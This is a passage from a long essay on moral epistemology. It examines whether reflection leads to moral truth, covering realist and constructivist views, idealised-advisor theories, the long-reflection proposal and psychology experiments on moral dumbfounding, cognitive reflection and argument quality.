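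Requiring logical consistency also removes less error than one might expect. Maria and Tom's original beliefs contradict each other because they are unqualified verdicts. But many moral beliefs are about reasons, and reasons can conflict without contradiction. The pleasure of a meal may be a reason to eat meat, while the animal's suffering is a reason not to. According to Hayward, people's inherited moral beliefs are mostly of this kind and seldom as strong as "there is never any reason to lie". Someone could therefore make her moral beliefs consistent while keeping nearly all of them.

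Philosophers usually also look for theories that are simple and systematic and that reduce conflict between principles. Hayward sees no reason to expect moral truth to have these features if it is independent of us. Liberty and equality, for example, may both matter, even though each can look objectionable to someone who cares only about the other. Scientists also prefer simple theories, but philosophers of science disagree about whether simplicity is a sign of truth, and any success it has had in science doesn't carry over to ethics. Hayward adds that if someone's moral judgements are messy but they believe moral truth must be tidy, the easiest way to resolve the tension is to give up that belief.

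He concludes that if non-naturalist realism is correct, philosophers' ethical theories are no more likely to be true than views that come from instinct or tradition. He sees this as a reason to doubt that kind of realism, but leaves open whether the argument also works against realists who identify moral facts with natural ones.

Contradictions between societies are enough to show that many people have been wrong about morality, so Hayward doesn't need his example of our ancestors' mistaken views on nepotism. Realists could object that the example relies on modern moral judgements, which is odd if reflection has made our judgements no better than our ancestors'. A stronger objection is that he defines rational reflection too narrowly, as reasoning from beliefs one already holds. Someone who learns that fish feel pain, or that her opinion of a policy changed when it began to benefit her, has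 new information that may help her identify a mistaken belief. She still needs some moral beliefs to interpret it, but these could be as uncontroversial as the belief that pain matters. This objection weakens Hayward's conclusion most where a dispute depends heavily on facts or identifiable bias, and much less where two people agree about both.

### Intuitions built for speed

*Against Reflective Equilibrium?*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, draws on Joshua Greene's work to make a different argument against reflective equilibrium. People's intuitions about cases depend on fast mental processes, which save time and effort but sacrifice some accuracy. These processes work well enough in common situations but predictably go wrong in some others. If reflective equilibrium finds principles that fit these intuitions, it will generalise their errors.

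The notes compare this to Aristotelian physics, which gives good enough answers for many everyday purposes but isn't true in general. Greene is concerned with moral problems for which we have too little evolutionary, cultural or personal experience. Deciding whether parents may edit an embryo's genes might be one such problem, unlike deciding whether to return a borrowed tool. But we often can't tell in advance which problems are unfamiliar in this way, so we can't simply avoid using the method on them.

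Defenders of reflection can reply that the psychological evidence for separate fast and slow processes in moral judgement may be weak. The American philosopher Peter Railton argues that fast processes can learn from experience and needn't be unreliable in new situations. Rawls also allowed only considered judgements as starting points, meaning those made under conditions that favour accurate judgement. But according to the notes, no conditions do so in a truly novel case, so this requirement would leave nothing substantial to start from.

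The best reply is that the argument describes the narrow form of reflective equilibrium. In the wide form, people can use evidence about their own psychology, including Greene's, to discount intuitions that come from an unreliable process. Scanlon thinks the method lets them consider every possible source of justification. This answers much of the objection, because someone who learns that her intuitions about gene editing are untrustworthy can set them aside. But it doesn't give her anything to replace them with. She could rely on a general principle instead, but debatable principles are arguably open to the same doubt.

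### Confidence without accuracy

The philosopher Hilary Kornblith argues in *On Reflection* (2012) that philosophers greatly overrate reflection on any subject. He judges reflection only by whether it leads to true beliefs, and he uses psychological experiments to argue that it often doesn't. Ambardekar (2024), in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, finds two arguments in Kornblith's work.

One argument against trusting reflection is that people must know why they hold a belief in order to correct it, and they often don't know. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers strongly favoured stockings at the right-hand end of a display, but explained their choices by things like the knit and the workmanship, not the position. The other argument is that people examine their own beliefs too gently, because they remember favourable evidence better and accept it more readily.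 Such reflection, which Kornblith calls little more than "self-congratulation", usually leaves people with the beliefs they began with and more confidence in them.

Suppose someone is right about 70 of 100 moral questions and averages 75% confidence in her answers. After a year of reflection she gives the same answers but is 95% confident. Her reliability hasn't changed, but she has become much more overconfident, and she will probably listen less to people who could correct her.

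Ambardekar accepts the experimental evidence for the sake of argument but rejects Kornblith's conclusion. A detective may suspect a butler because of a racial prejudice he doesn't recognise. If he rechecks the evidence and notices that it points to someone else, he can correct his mistake without learning what caused it. This answers the first argument well when the evidence is independent of the prejudice, as fingerprints are. In ethics, the evidence often includes the person's own intuitions, which the same prejudice may have produced.

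Against the second argument, Ambardekar points out that Kornblith's evidence concerns people who reflect alone. People are much better at finding faults in other people's arguments than in their own. In one experiment, researchers showed participants their own earlier arguments as if someone else had written them, and more than half of those who were fooled rejected the arguments. On a set of three puzzles like the bat and ball, about 83% of people working alone get at least one wrong, while groups of three or more reportedly get none wrong.

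These results are encouraging, but someone who has solved a puzzle can usually show the others why her answer is right, and moral disagreements rarely end that way. Ambardekar notes that people sometimes become more entrenched when others challenge their moral or political views. Groups of like-minded people also tend to become more extreme. In Ambardekar's historical examples, decades of public debate helped persuade many British defenders of slavery that it was evil, but vigorous debate in the United States did not prevent a civil war over it. The British example is evidence that debate can change moral beliefs on a large scale, but we can count the change as an improvement only if we already know that slavery is wrong. Most of us think we do. To find out whether debate is reliable in general, though, we would need cases where the answer is more contested. Ambardekar claims only that Kornblith's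 evidence doesn't show that debate is unreliable.

### Which moral beliefs are in doubt

If Street's argument works, it applies to every moral belief that realists hold, even those almost nobody disputes, such as that parents should care for their children. Street concludes that we should give up realism rather than become sceptics about all value, because anti-realists can explain how evolution could have influenced our values without leading us away from the truth about them.

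Shafer-Landau and Terence Cuneo try to protect the undisputed beliefs in another way. They argue that claims such as "cruelty is wrong" are conceptual truths, which people can know by understanding the concepts. McKay replies that we can learn from the concept of a mermaid that any mermaid has a tail, but not that mermaids exist. Similarly, if wrongness is part of the concept of cruelty, we still need to know whether any real act is cruel in that sense. He also points out that error theorists understand these concepts but reject the claims. Even if the conceptual argument succeeds, it would protect only very general claims. Maria and Tom could both accept that cruelty is wrong while disagreeing about meat.

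Another common reply is that Street's argument proves too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a Harvard course handout, explains that the same reasoning seems to threaten realism about reasons for belief. Few people think that what we have reason to believe about the age of the earth depends on our attitudes. McKay answers a similar worry about science and mathematics by pointing out that accurate beliefs about causes and quantities helped our ancestors survive. That explains our grasp of facts better than it explains our knowledge of what counts as a good reason for belief, and Street must rely on such reasons to persuade anyone of her own argument.

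The other arguments are more limited. Hayward allows people to keep assuming that their present moral beliefs are largely correct, provided they expect to find many errors among them. His point about conflicting moral codes gives people most reason to doubt the beliefs on which societies differ, though he doesn't say which beliefs are wrong. Greene's argument mainly concerns unfamiliar problems and debatable principles. Someone who accepts both arguments can remain confident that torturing people for fun is wrong, but doubt that more reflection would tell her whether eating meat is wrong.

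## The view that reflection settles moral answers instead of discovering them

Street gave up realism in response to her own argument. On views like hers, people don't have to detect an independent truth when they reflect, because reflecting well makes an answer right for them. A doctor may discover that a baby has a fever, but parents who think for weeks and then name the baby Ruth haven't discovered that her name was already Ruth. Some philosophers think moral reflection is more like choosing the name, though they still want to explain how people can get moral questions wrong.

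### Ideal advisors and constructivism

According to ideal-advisor theories, what is good for a person is what a better-informed version of her would want for her. Peter Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. If he knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without error, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids, so drinking them is good for him. The theory asks what the informed Lonnie would want for the actual one because the actual Lonnie may need things, such as a doctor, that someone who knows everything does not.

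A realist can agree that a fully informed person would approve of what is good, because she would recognize that it is good. Ideal-advisor theories reverse this explanation, so that her approval makes the thing good. Railton counts himself a realist because Lonnie, the man in his example, can be wrong about what he would want if he were better informed. But the fact Lonnie can be wrong about still depends on what someone would think, unlike the moral truths that Huemer believes in.

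Under Street's constructivism, which doesn't need a hypothetical advisor, a person has a reason to do something if the judgement that she has one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other values, given the facts. Suppose a woman decides to cut off her brother over an unpaid debt. If she cares far more about her family than about money, her decision may be a mistake by her own standards, even if she never notices.

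This view implies that a person with consistently cruel values would be making no mistake. Street accepts this even for an imaginary version of the Roman emperor Caligula whose delight in torture doesn't conflict with any of his other values. Other people would still have good reason to stop him. Many realists think this implication refutes the theory. Street replies that someone so consistently cruel would be very unlike any actual human being, so our reactions to real villains are a poor guide to the case.

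### Deferring to one's idealised values

The researcher Lukas Gloor turns this idea into practical advice in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*. Someone who is unsure whether it is good to create additional happy people can discount her present hunches and try to act on her idealised values. To make those values less vague, Gloor describes an environment she might reflect in. In his favourite version, she stays in a comfortable house by a lake, with an AI system to advise her and as much time as she likes. She can talk to simulated philosophers, or run experiments on copies of her younger self to find out how her views depend on her upbringing.

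Gloor argues that deferring to idealised values makes sense whether or not moral realism is true. If there are objective moral truths, careful reflection is our best hope of finding them, and if even ideal reflection would miss them, we never had a chance of finding them anyway. If there are no such truths, a person can still learn something she cares about from her idealised values. She can therefore start reflecting without first settling whether realism is true.

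The argument is weaker if realism is true and reflection is unreliable. Maria and Tom could then lose true beliefs by making their views consistent, so people who reflect badly sometimes do have something to lose. Gloor adds that if anti-realism is true, someone who already has firm convictions and understands the alternatives well may lose something that matters to her by reopening every question. He therefore thinks people can reasonably differ in how much they defer to reflection. If a person's only reason to defer more is that realism might be true, he thinks the weight she gives that reason should depend on how likely she finds realism.

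### Choosing between procedures

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith once treated a view of this kind as his best guess about ethics, but he came to doubt that idealised values could have the authority people hope for. If a robot's goal of making paperclips were written into a fixed place in its program, its designers could make it cleverer and better informed without changing that goal. Human values have no such fixed place, so idealisation has to form coherent values from desires, habits and principles, many of which conflict. Nobody can check the procedure by asking whether it preserved a person's true values, because on this theory those values are whatever the procedure produces.

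A blow to the head could give someone new values, but it obviously wouldn't make them right for her. Carlsmith imagines a harder case, in which a novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She now regards the book as brainwashing, but after reading it she would say that it had opened her eyes. A realist could ask whether egoism is true. But if ideal reflection is what makes values right, the altruist first has to know whether ideal reflection includes reading the book.

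The usual answer is that ideal reflection includes all relevant information. Carlsmith doubts that this would be enough. A fully informed version of a person might need a brain the size of a galaxy, and it might want to fill the universe with machines whose appeal it couldn't explain to her. She would have trouble telling whether it had discovered something precious or gone badly wrong. Complete knowledge of the world would also leave many conflicts unresolved. She would still have to decide how far to trust a simple principle over a strong intuition about a case.

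Someone choosing a procedure for moral reflection could use the one she favours now, but she may be torn between several. She might also learn that her favourite would make her abandon something she cherishes, and reasonably distrust it for that reason. Asking which procedure her idealised self would choose is no better, because she would already need a procedure to work out what that self is like. Nearly any procedure could also win the approval of the person who has gone through it, since someone who can brainwash a person can probably also make him grateful for it.

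### The same arguments in a different order

Even two procedures that give a person the same information can lead her to different values. Reflection is path dependent when its outcome depends on where a person starts or the order in which she encounters the arguments. Gloor suggests testing whether someone would end up with different values if she read Parfit or Singer after the blog LessWrong instead of before it. He observes that the ethical views of people in effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible, tend to vary with where they live and what they read first.

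Suppose Leila has $1,000 a month to give away and splits it equally between strangers in poor countries and relatives who need help. She then reads two books. One, by Singer, argues that distance doesn't matter and that she should give all the money to strangers. The other argues that she should give it all to her family. Whichever book she reads first moves her halfway to its conclusion. She then adjusts her other beliefs to fit and becomes attached to the result, so the second book moves her only a quarter of the way from there to its own conclusion.

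| Order of reading | Strangers' share at first | After the first book | After the second book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer first | $500 | $750 | $562.50 |
| Family first | $500 | $250 | $437.50 |

If Leila reads the books in one order, she ends up giving most of the money to strangers, and if she reads them in the other, she gives most of it to her family. She need not have made any factual or logical mistake either way. A realist would say that at least one of these divisions is wrong, and could ask which order is more likely to mislead people. But if Leila's reflection is what makes a division right for her, there may be no answer to which one is right. Gloor would call her values under-defined, meaning that her beliefs and psychology don't pick out a unique set of values as hers. She could average the two results and go back to $500, but somebody would have to choose that procedure too.

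One could reply that the differences would disappear if Leila reflected for long enough, perhaps after a hundred more books. Carlsmith allows that this might happen, but it doesn't follow from the theory. He also suggests that people could tolerate some vagueness, as they do with the word "bald". Spending the money on torturing cats would still be a mistake for Leila, because hardly any plausible version of her reflection would lead her to do it. This seems right, but it gives her little help where thoughtful versions of herself would disagree, and those are the questions on which she most needs it.

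Carlsmith concludes that reflection can't relieve people of having to choose. When a friend was distressed that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self's authority. He treats idealised selves as possible advisers, and holds that "you must actively create yourself, often in the here and now".

Gloor partly agrees. To design a process of reflection, a person has to decide whom to reflect with, whether to alter her own mind and when to stop. If she is competent to decide these things before reflecting, he asks why she shouldn't form some moral convictions then too. He adds that reflecting in a peaceful house by a lake might itself change her values, since nobody there urgently needs her help.

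With this change, the view no longer needs one perfect procedure, but it loses much of its appeal. If Leila may reject the result of even ideal reflection, her choice settles the matter and reflection only informs that choice. It is also harder to explain how her choice could be mistaken. Carlsmith admits he has no worked-out account of how such choices avoid being arbitrary.

### The long reflection

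The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed that humanity as a whole should reflect before it makes irreversible choices. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord describes three phases. People would first reduce existential risk, the danger of human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential, to a lasting low level. They would then spend a long period, which he calls the long reflection, working out what they want. Only afterwards would they take steps that could determine much of the future, such as redesigning human biology.

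*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA 2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill explains the idea. He thinks people today probably hold moral views as bad as Aristotle's defence of slavery, and that settling other planets now could spread those errors. He imagines 10 billion people debating what is valuable for 10,000 years. If humanity survives for a billion years, that would be a small part of its future, equivalent to about seven hours of an 80-year life. MacAskill is sympathetic to realism, but people who disagree about metaethics could support the plan for the reasons Gloor gives. They might also compromise, with part of civilisation devoted to art and ordinary flourishing and another part to pure bliss. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill still argued against aiming at one particular utopia, because people might lock in mistakes they can't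 yet see.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) offers a reason to hope that people could reach an excellent future even if very few possible futures are excellent. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to shape metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers were trying to build them. The comparison supports this hope only if people come to agree on a goal, or can at least compromise. Engineers could also test whether an aeroplane flew, while people may have no comparable way to check whether a future is excellent.

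The economist Robin Hanson attacked the proposal in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021). Ord wants only enough binding international constraints to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. Hanson replies that these wouldn't prevent irreversible change. Many small choices about work, family and technology tend to move in the same direction, and within decades they add up to changes that people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive control than preventing nuclear war, and Hanson thinks it would amount to world government. People would also grow used to a static society and come to regard it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

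Defenders can reply that the long reflection needn't freeze society. People could keep changing how they live, even in ways that would be very costly to undo, as long as they kept debating and ruled out irreversible steps. This answers the charge that the plan requires control over every small choice. But it leaves unclear how costly a reversal has to be before it counts as impossible, and gradual changes can still shape the values of the people doing the reflecting. Defenders also point out that without coordination, humanity may go extinct or the future may be governed by whoever wins a competition for power. That is a good reason to restrain the most dangerous choices, but not to wait thousands of years before making the others.

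Other critics doubt that the reflection would work even if humanity could arrange it. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker doubts that people could solve moral philosophy in a vacuum. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that restricting physical progress could damage people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans are bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad, so they would first need a long process of correcting their own flaws, which might fail.

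Path dependence adds a political problem because, if reflection settles moral answers, whoever designs the debate helps decide them. MacAskill says that much depends on how people set up the long reflection. A bad set-up may also hide a moral truth that is independent of us, but in that case a later generation could in principle discover the error.

### Where the evidence could help

No experiment can show directly whether moral truths exist independently of us. But the three views of reflection imply different predictions about what happens when people reflect, and researchers can test some of them.

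| Question | If reflection tracks moral truth | If it can't be trusted to | If it settles the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does thinking harder improve ordinary people's moral judgements? | Order and wording should influence them less | These influences should persist, perhaps with more confidence | People should make fewer mistakes by their own standards |
| Does training in moral philosophy help? | Philosophers should judge more reliably | Philosophers should be about as error-prone as anyone else | Philosophers should be better at working out what their values imply |
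| Do ethics experts judge better than the public? | Experts should do better on values as well as facts | Any advantage should be limited to facts | Experts should have no special authority over other people's values |
| Does moral inquiry converge? | Agreement should grow even among people who began far apart | Agreement should mostly reflect shared assumptions | Agreement should depend on how similar people's values were at the start |
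| Were reflective thinkers ahead of their societies' morals? | They should have noticed moral errors earlier | They should mostly have defended the prejudices of their time | They should have been ahead where their society's practices conflicted with its own values |

These are tendencies, so a defender of any of the three views could explain away a single bad result. Convergence bears most directly on realism. Gloor thinks the kind of realism that would matter in practice predicts that sophisticated reasoners would agree after ideal reflection. MacAskill says he would become more suspicious of the idea that there is a fact of the matter if well-informed people still failed to converge after a vast amount of time. The other questions matter to anti-realists too, because even if Leila sets the standard herself, she needs to know whether thinking harder will correct her mistakes.

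## Experiments on whether thinking harder improves ordinary people's moral judgements

Psychologists have tried to make people reflect on moral questions by arguing with them, giving them time to think, setting them puzzles whose intuitive answers are wrong, and teaching them ethics. These experiments can show whether people's judgements changed, and some can also show whether the judgements became more consistent. Without a list of correct answers, they can't directly show whether the judgements became more accurate, so calling a change an improvement requires a further moral assumption.

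### Moral dumbfounding

In the best-known story in this research, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, have sex once while travelling together. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, interviewed about 30 American students about this story and several others. When a student condemned the siblings, the interviewer played devil's advocate and pointed out that nobody had been harmed. The share of students who said the act was OK rose from 20% at the start to 32% by the end. Many of the others ran out of arguments but insisted it was still wrong.

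The researchers called this moral dumbfounding, which means holding on to a moral judgement without being able to give a reason for it. Students admitted to this 38 times when discussing the siblings, but only twice when discussing Heinz, a man who steals a drug to save his wife. In *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) proposed that people usually reach moral judgements intuitively, then use reasoning to justify them. If so, thinking harder might only give people better justifications for what they already believe.

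In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) argued that the students had reasons all along. They asked 24 undergraduates to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The average was 83 for the claim that the siblings kept their secret, but only 25 for the claim that their relationship was unharmed and 20 for the claim that the act had no bad consequences. People who don't believe an act is harmless have an ordinary reason to condemn it.

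The researchers then interviewed another 28 students, using a script modelled on the original one. Of the 21 who condemned the siblings, 15 endorsed a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong. Yet all 21 doubted that it would have no bad consequences. When the interviewers pointed out the mismatch, most of the students they asked said they had felt pressured, or had thought they were supposed to assume that no harm would occur. Some had dropped reasons that the interviewer's argument didn't address. One was that the siblings had risked harm, which would be true even if no harm resulted, just as a drunk driver is reckless even if he gets home safely.

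In a third study, 53 students answered surveys over six weeks. Only 14 accepted both that the siblings did no harm and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. The researchers interviewed the four of these 14 who had condemned the siblings. One man said he had only meant to report what society thinks. Two women acknowledged that their answers were inconsistent. One withdrew her condemnation, and the other gave up the principle about harm. The remaining man, about 2% of the sample, kept condemning the act without a supporting reason.

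Like Maria and Tom in the example about eating meat, the two women became more consistent by giving up different beliefs, and they ended up disagreeing about the siblings. Trying to be consistent may also explain some order effects. According to *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, people who have already judged one case seem willing to judge the next more strictly to match it, but not more leniently.

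Other researchers still find dumbfounding, though less often than the original figures suggested. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) repeated the interviews and found that people admitted to having no reason at a rate of 17%. When people answered on a computer, with no interviewer pressing them, the rate was 20% among students and 16% in an online sample.

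In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested 165 Chinese students, 181 Indians and 253 people mostly from the Middle East and North Africa. Participants read counterarguments and then chose one of three answers: there was nothing wrong, they had a valid reason for thinking it wrong, or it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. Between 9% and 38% chose the last answer, depending on the story and the sample. The researchers tested whether these rates were above zero, which is an easy test to pass because careless clicking would produce some of those answers. They also cite earlier work by their group that put the false exclusion rate at 50% for Royzman's criteria and less than 10% for their own. Dumbfounding is therefore probably real but uncommon for any one story.

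The counterarguments seldom changed people's judgements. In the Chinese and Indian samples, the average rating of each story was about the same before and after. Average confidence hardly changed either, so there was little sign of the growing confidence Kornblith describes. People were more flexible about a milder case. In the mainly Middle Eastern sample, the number who thought a man was wrong to break a promise to his dying mother fell from 75 to 47.

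Someone who is dumbfounded may still be right. A native speaker can recognise an ungrammatical sentence without knowing the rule it breaks, and a person who loses an argument to a practised interviewer may be sensible to keep her view. But if someone's verdict doesn't depend on the reasons she gives, refuting those reasons won't correct it when it is mistaken.

### The Cognitive Reflection Test

Other researchers try to measure or encourage reflection with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers that includes the bat and ball. In another of the puzzles, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and people have to work out how long it took to cover half the lake. The answer is 47 days, but people are tempted to say 24. Byrd reports that when people think aloud while solving non-mathematical puzzles of this kind, the best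 predictor of success is whether they reconsider their first answer.

In *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (2012), Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene used the test to put people in a reflective frame of mind. Some participants did the puzzles before judging three moral dilemmas, and others did them afterwards. Each dilemma involved killing one person to save several, for example by pushing a workman off a footbridge to stop a trolley. Philosophers call approval of such killings utilitarian, after the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. Participants who did the puzzles first rated the killings more acceptable, averaging 3.77 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.25 in the other group. Among those who did the puzzles first, people who solved more of them gave more utilitarian answers (a correlation of 0.39).

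*Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)* (Pereira, 2024) describes the later attempts to repeat this result. Paxton and colleagues found it again in 2014 with a different dilemma, but their comparison included only about 17 people. Attie and Knobe (2017) and Fereday (2019) did not find it.

The size of each experiment affects how much these failures count. The original effect was 0.43 standard deviations, usually written *d* = 0.43. If an effect of size *d* is real and there are *n* people in each group, the chance that an experiment will detect it at the usual 5% significance level is roughly

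Φ(*d*√(*n*/2) − 1.96),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The last column of the table applies this formula with *d* = 0.43, assuming that the two groups were equal in size.

| Experiment | People compared | Puzzles first | Dilemmas first | Effect (*d*) | Chance of detecting *d* = 0.43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) | 92 | 3.77 | 3.25 | 0.43 | 54% |
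| Attie and Knobe (2017) | 298 | 3.19 | 2.99 | 0.13 | 96% |
| Fereday (2019) | 84 | 3.54 | 3.66 | −0.08 | 50% |

Fereday's failure to find an effect proves little, because an experiment of that size would miss a real effect of 0.43 half the time. Attie and Knobe would almost certainly have detected an effect that large. They may have missed a much smaller one, but it would matter little in practice.

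Alternatively, the puzzles may no longer make people reflect, because most of Fereday's participants had seen them before. Pereira therefore designed a "rescue" of the experiment with less familiar puzzles, such as how many months have 28 days (all twelve do). FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that a student rescue also failed, as people who saw the puzzles first were no more utilitarian.

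Some studies find that people who score well on the Cognitive Reflection Test give more utilitarian answers, even when nobody prompts them to reflect. Byrd notes that other studies have failed to find this link, and that researchers have also linked reflection to deontological judgements, which follow moral norms such as a rule against killing. Baron, Scott and colleagues (2015), in *Why does the Cognitive Reflection Test (sometimes) predict utilitarian moral judgment*, found that puzzles with no obvious tempting answer can predict utilitarian judgements just as well. This suggests that high scorers may approach dilemmas differently from the start, rather than correcting a first reaction that everyone shares. *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?* (2014) connects reflection with where people draw the boundaries of morality, a link that political views, age and education did not fully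 explain. But such correlations can't establish that reflecting would change anyone's mind.

### Good and bad arguments

In their other experiment, Paxton, Ungar and Greene tested whether people who have time to think respond more to good arguments than to bad ones. Participants read about Julie and Mark and then read either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. The strong argument was that people evolved to feel disgust at incest because it can produce unhealthy children, and that this gives no reason to condemn a couple who use contraception. The weak argument was that the siblings' lovemaking added to the amount of love in the world. Some participants answered immediately, and others had two minutes to think first.

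*Reflektovani a usuzovani v moralnim rozhodovani*, Sykora's Czech account of the study, reports that the strength of the argument made a difference to the 142 participants only when they had extra time. Those who had time found the siblings' act more acceptable after the strong argument than after the weak one. If the researchers are right about which argument is stronger, this would be better evidence for optimists than a simple change of opinion, because it suggests that reflection helps people tell good reasons from bad ones. But their strong argument is a debunking argument much like Singer's, and critics of such arguments might not find it convincing.

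*Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), which has the same main title as the original paper, reports two preregistered replications. Neither reproduced the original finding that time to think makes people more sensitive to the quality of an argument. In the first, with 347 Czech students, neither the strength of the argument nor the time to think influenced judgements. In the second, with 717 students, the strong argument had a very small effect, but it was no larger among those who had time to think. The researchers allow that the original finding might hold only for certain people or settings.

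In *Reasons Probably Won't Change Your Mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) gave people more to reflect on than a single argument for two minutes. Participants chose between two options in a moral dilemma, then read reasons for their choice, reasons for the other option, or both. They were more likely to change their minds after reading only opposing reasons than after reading only supporting ones, but the difference was consistently small. Most kept their original answer whichever reasons they read. They also rated reasons for their own choice as better than reasons against it, which fits Kornblith's claim that people don't examine their own beliefs critically enough.

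If a dilemma has a correct answer, this resistance limits how much reflection can help. Suppose 100 people split evenly between two answers, one of them correct, and ten people switch after reading the reasons. Even if all ten switched to the correct answer, 40 people would still be wrong. Some people would probably switch in each direction, so the gain would be smaller. But people may be reasonable to keep their answers, since many have already heard the usual arguments about killing one person to save five and would learn little from reading them again.

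### Why a more utilitarian answer may not be a better one

Kahane observes that Greene's research is striking because it ties a way of thinking to a particular kind of moral conclusion. Even if slow deliberation produced utilitarian answers and quick intuition produced deontological ones, that wouldn't show that utilitarians are right. Utilitarians and their critics disagree about whether we may kill one person to save five, so a researcher who counts utilitarian answers as correct has assumed that the critics are wrong. Adding that people reached those answers by reflecting wouldn't help unless we already knew that reflection leads people towards moral truth.

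People can also give utilitarian answers without caring more about the greater good. Someone might approve of pushing the workman because she wants to save five lives, or because killing doesn't bother her much. *The Mismeasure of Morals* (Bartels and Pizarro, 2011) found that people who gave more utilitarian answers to dilemmas like these scored higher on a measure of psychopathic traits.

Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations in Moral Decision Making*, separate these two motives with pairs of dilemmas. In one dilemma of each pair, killing someone produces the best outcome, for example because it saves five people. In the other, it doesn't, perhaps because it only saves five empty trolley cars. Their model supposes that a person judges by outcomes with probability *U*. When she doesn't, she rejects the killing with probability *D*, because she objects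 to doing harm. The shares of killings that she rejects are then

- (1 − *U*)*D* where killing has the best outcome, and
- *U* + (1 − *U*)*D* where it does not.

Subtracting the first share from the second gives *U*, and dividing the first by 1 − *U* gives *D*. The table applies this to invented figures.

| | Rejects killing with the best outcome | Rejects killing without it | Concern for outcomes (*U*) | Objection to harm (*D*) |
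|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reflecting | 60% | 80% | 20% | 75% |
| After, if both concerns grow | 60% | 90% | 30% | 86% |
| After, if only the objection to harm weakens | 40% | 60% | 20% | 50% |

An experiment that used only the usual dilemmas, in which killing has the best outcome, would not detect the change in the middle row, even though the person now takes both outcomes and harm more seriously. The change in the last row would look like a large utilitarian shift, even though she cares no more about outcomes than before. This is one reason to be careful with Paxton, Ungar and Greene's experiment and the failures to replicate it, none of which measured the two concerns separately.

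A more recent experiment did distinguish between concerns of this kind, and its result is not what Greene's theory would predict. According to *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025), a news report on the research, thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms but did not change their sensitivity to consequences or their general preference for acting or not acting. Deontologists have no more right than utilitarians to call this an improvement, but the result makes it harder to claim that reflection naturally favours utilitarianism.

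### Impartiality and agreement

Perhaps reflection helps more when it targets a particular bias. Rawls proposed that people choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", as if they didn't know their own position in society. *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) applied the idea to individual dilemmas in seven experiments with 6,261 participants. In the footbridge case, participants first imagined that they were equally likely to be any of the six people whose lives were at stake, and said what they would want to happen. They then judged the ordinary version of the case.

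After this exercise, people were more likely to choose the greater good in the footbridge case, a medical dilemma and a question about driverless cars. They were also more likely to give real money to the more effective of two charities. The researchers registered four of the experiments in advance, and further tests suggested that the effect did not come merely from thinking about probabilities or taking someone else's perspective. These experiments are much stronger evidence that reasoning can change judgements than Paxton, Ungar and Greene's.

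Whether the new judgements are more accurate depends on whether the veil is a good test of what is right. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six has a five-in-six chance of surviving if the workman dies, and only a one-in-six chance otherwise. If she wants to survive, the exercise almost guarantees a utilitarian answer. It prevents one clear source of bias, which is favouring herself. But a critic could say that it also removes something important, because the workman can object that someone is about to kill him, and the other five have no such complaint. Rawls thought that people behind his veil would protect basic liberties and the worst-off members of society rather than choose utilitarianism.

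People reasoned on their own in the experiments above, but *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas et al., 2019) studied discussion among live crowds in two countries, with 3,288 people in one study and 582 in the other. Participants rated how acceptable controversial actions were, then tried to agree on a rating in groups of three. The groups that agreed often included one person who was confident in a moderate view and others who held extreme views with little confidence. These confident moderates had the most influence on the group's answer, and the researchers think they acted as mediators.

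Agreement of this kind can reduce error even if nobody has found a better argument. Suppose three people rate an act 0, 5 and 10 on a scale of acceptability, and then agree on 5. If the correct rating is 5, their average error falls from 3.3 points to zero. If it is 0, their average error stays at 5 points. In general, when everyone in a group moves to the group's average, their average error can't increase, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

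But people could get this benefit by averaging their answers without any discussion. Agreeing can also make some people's answers worse. If the correct rating is 0, one of the three was exactly right before the discussion and nobody was afterwards. If the act were owning a slave, a compromise between an abolitionist and a slave owner would be more moderate than either view, but it would move the abolitionist away from the truth. Navajas and colleagues' experiments show how groups reach agreement, but not whether the answers they agree on are better.

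### Classes on the ethics of eating meat

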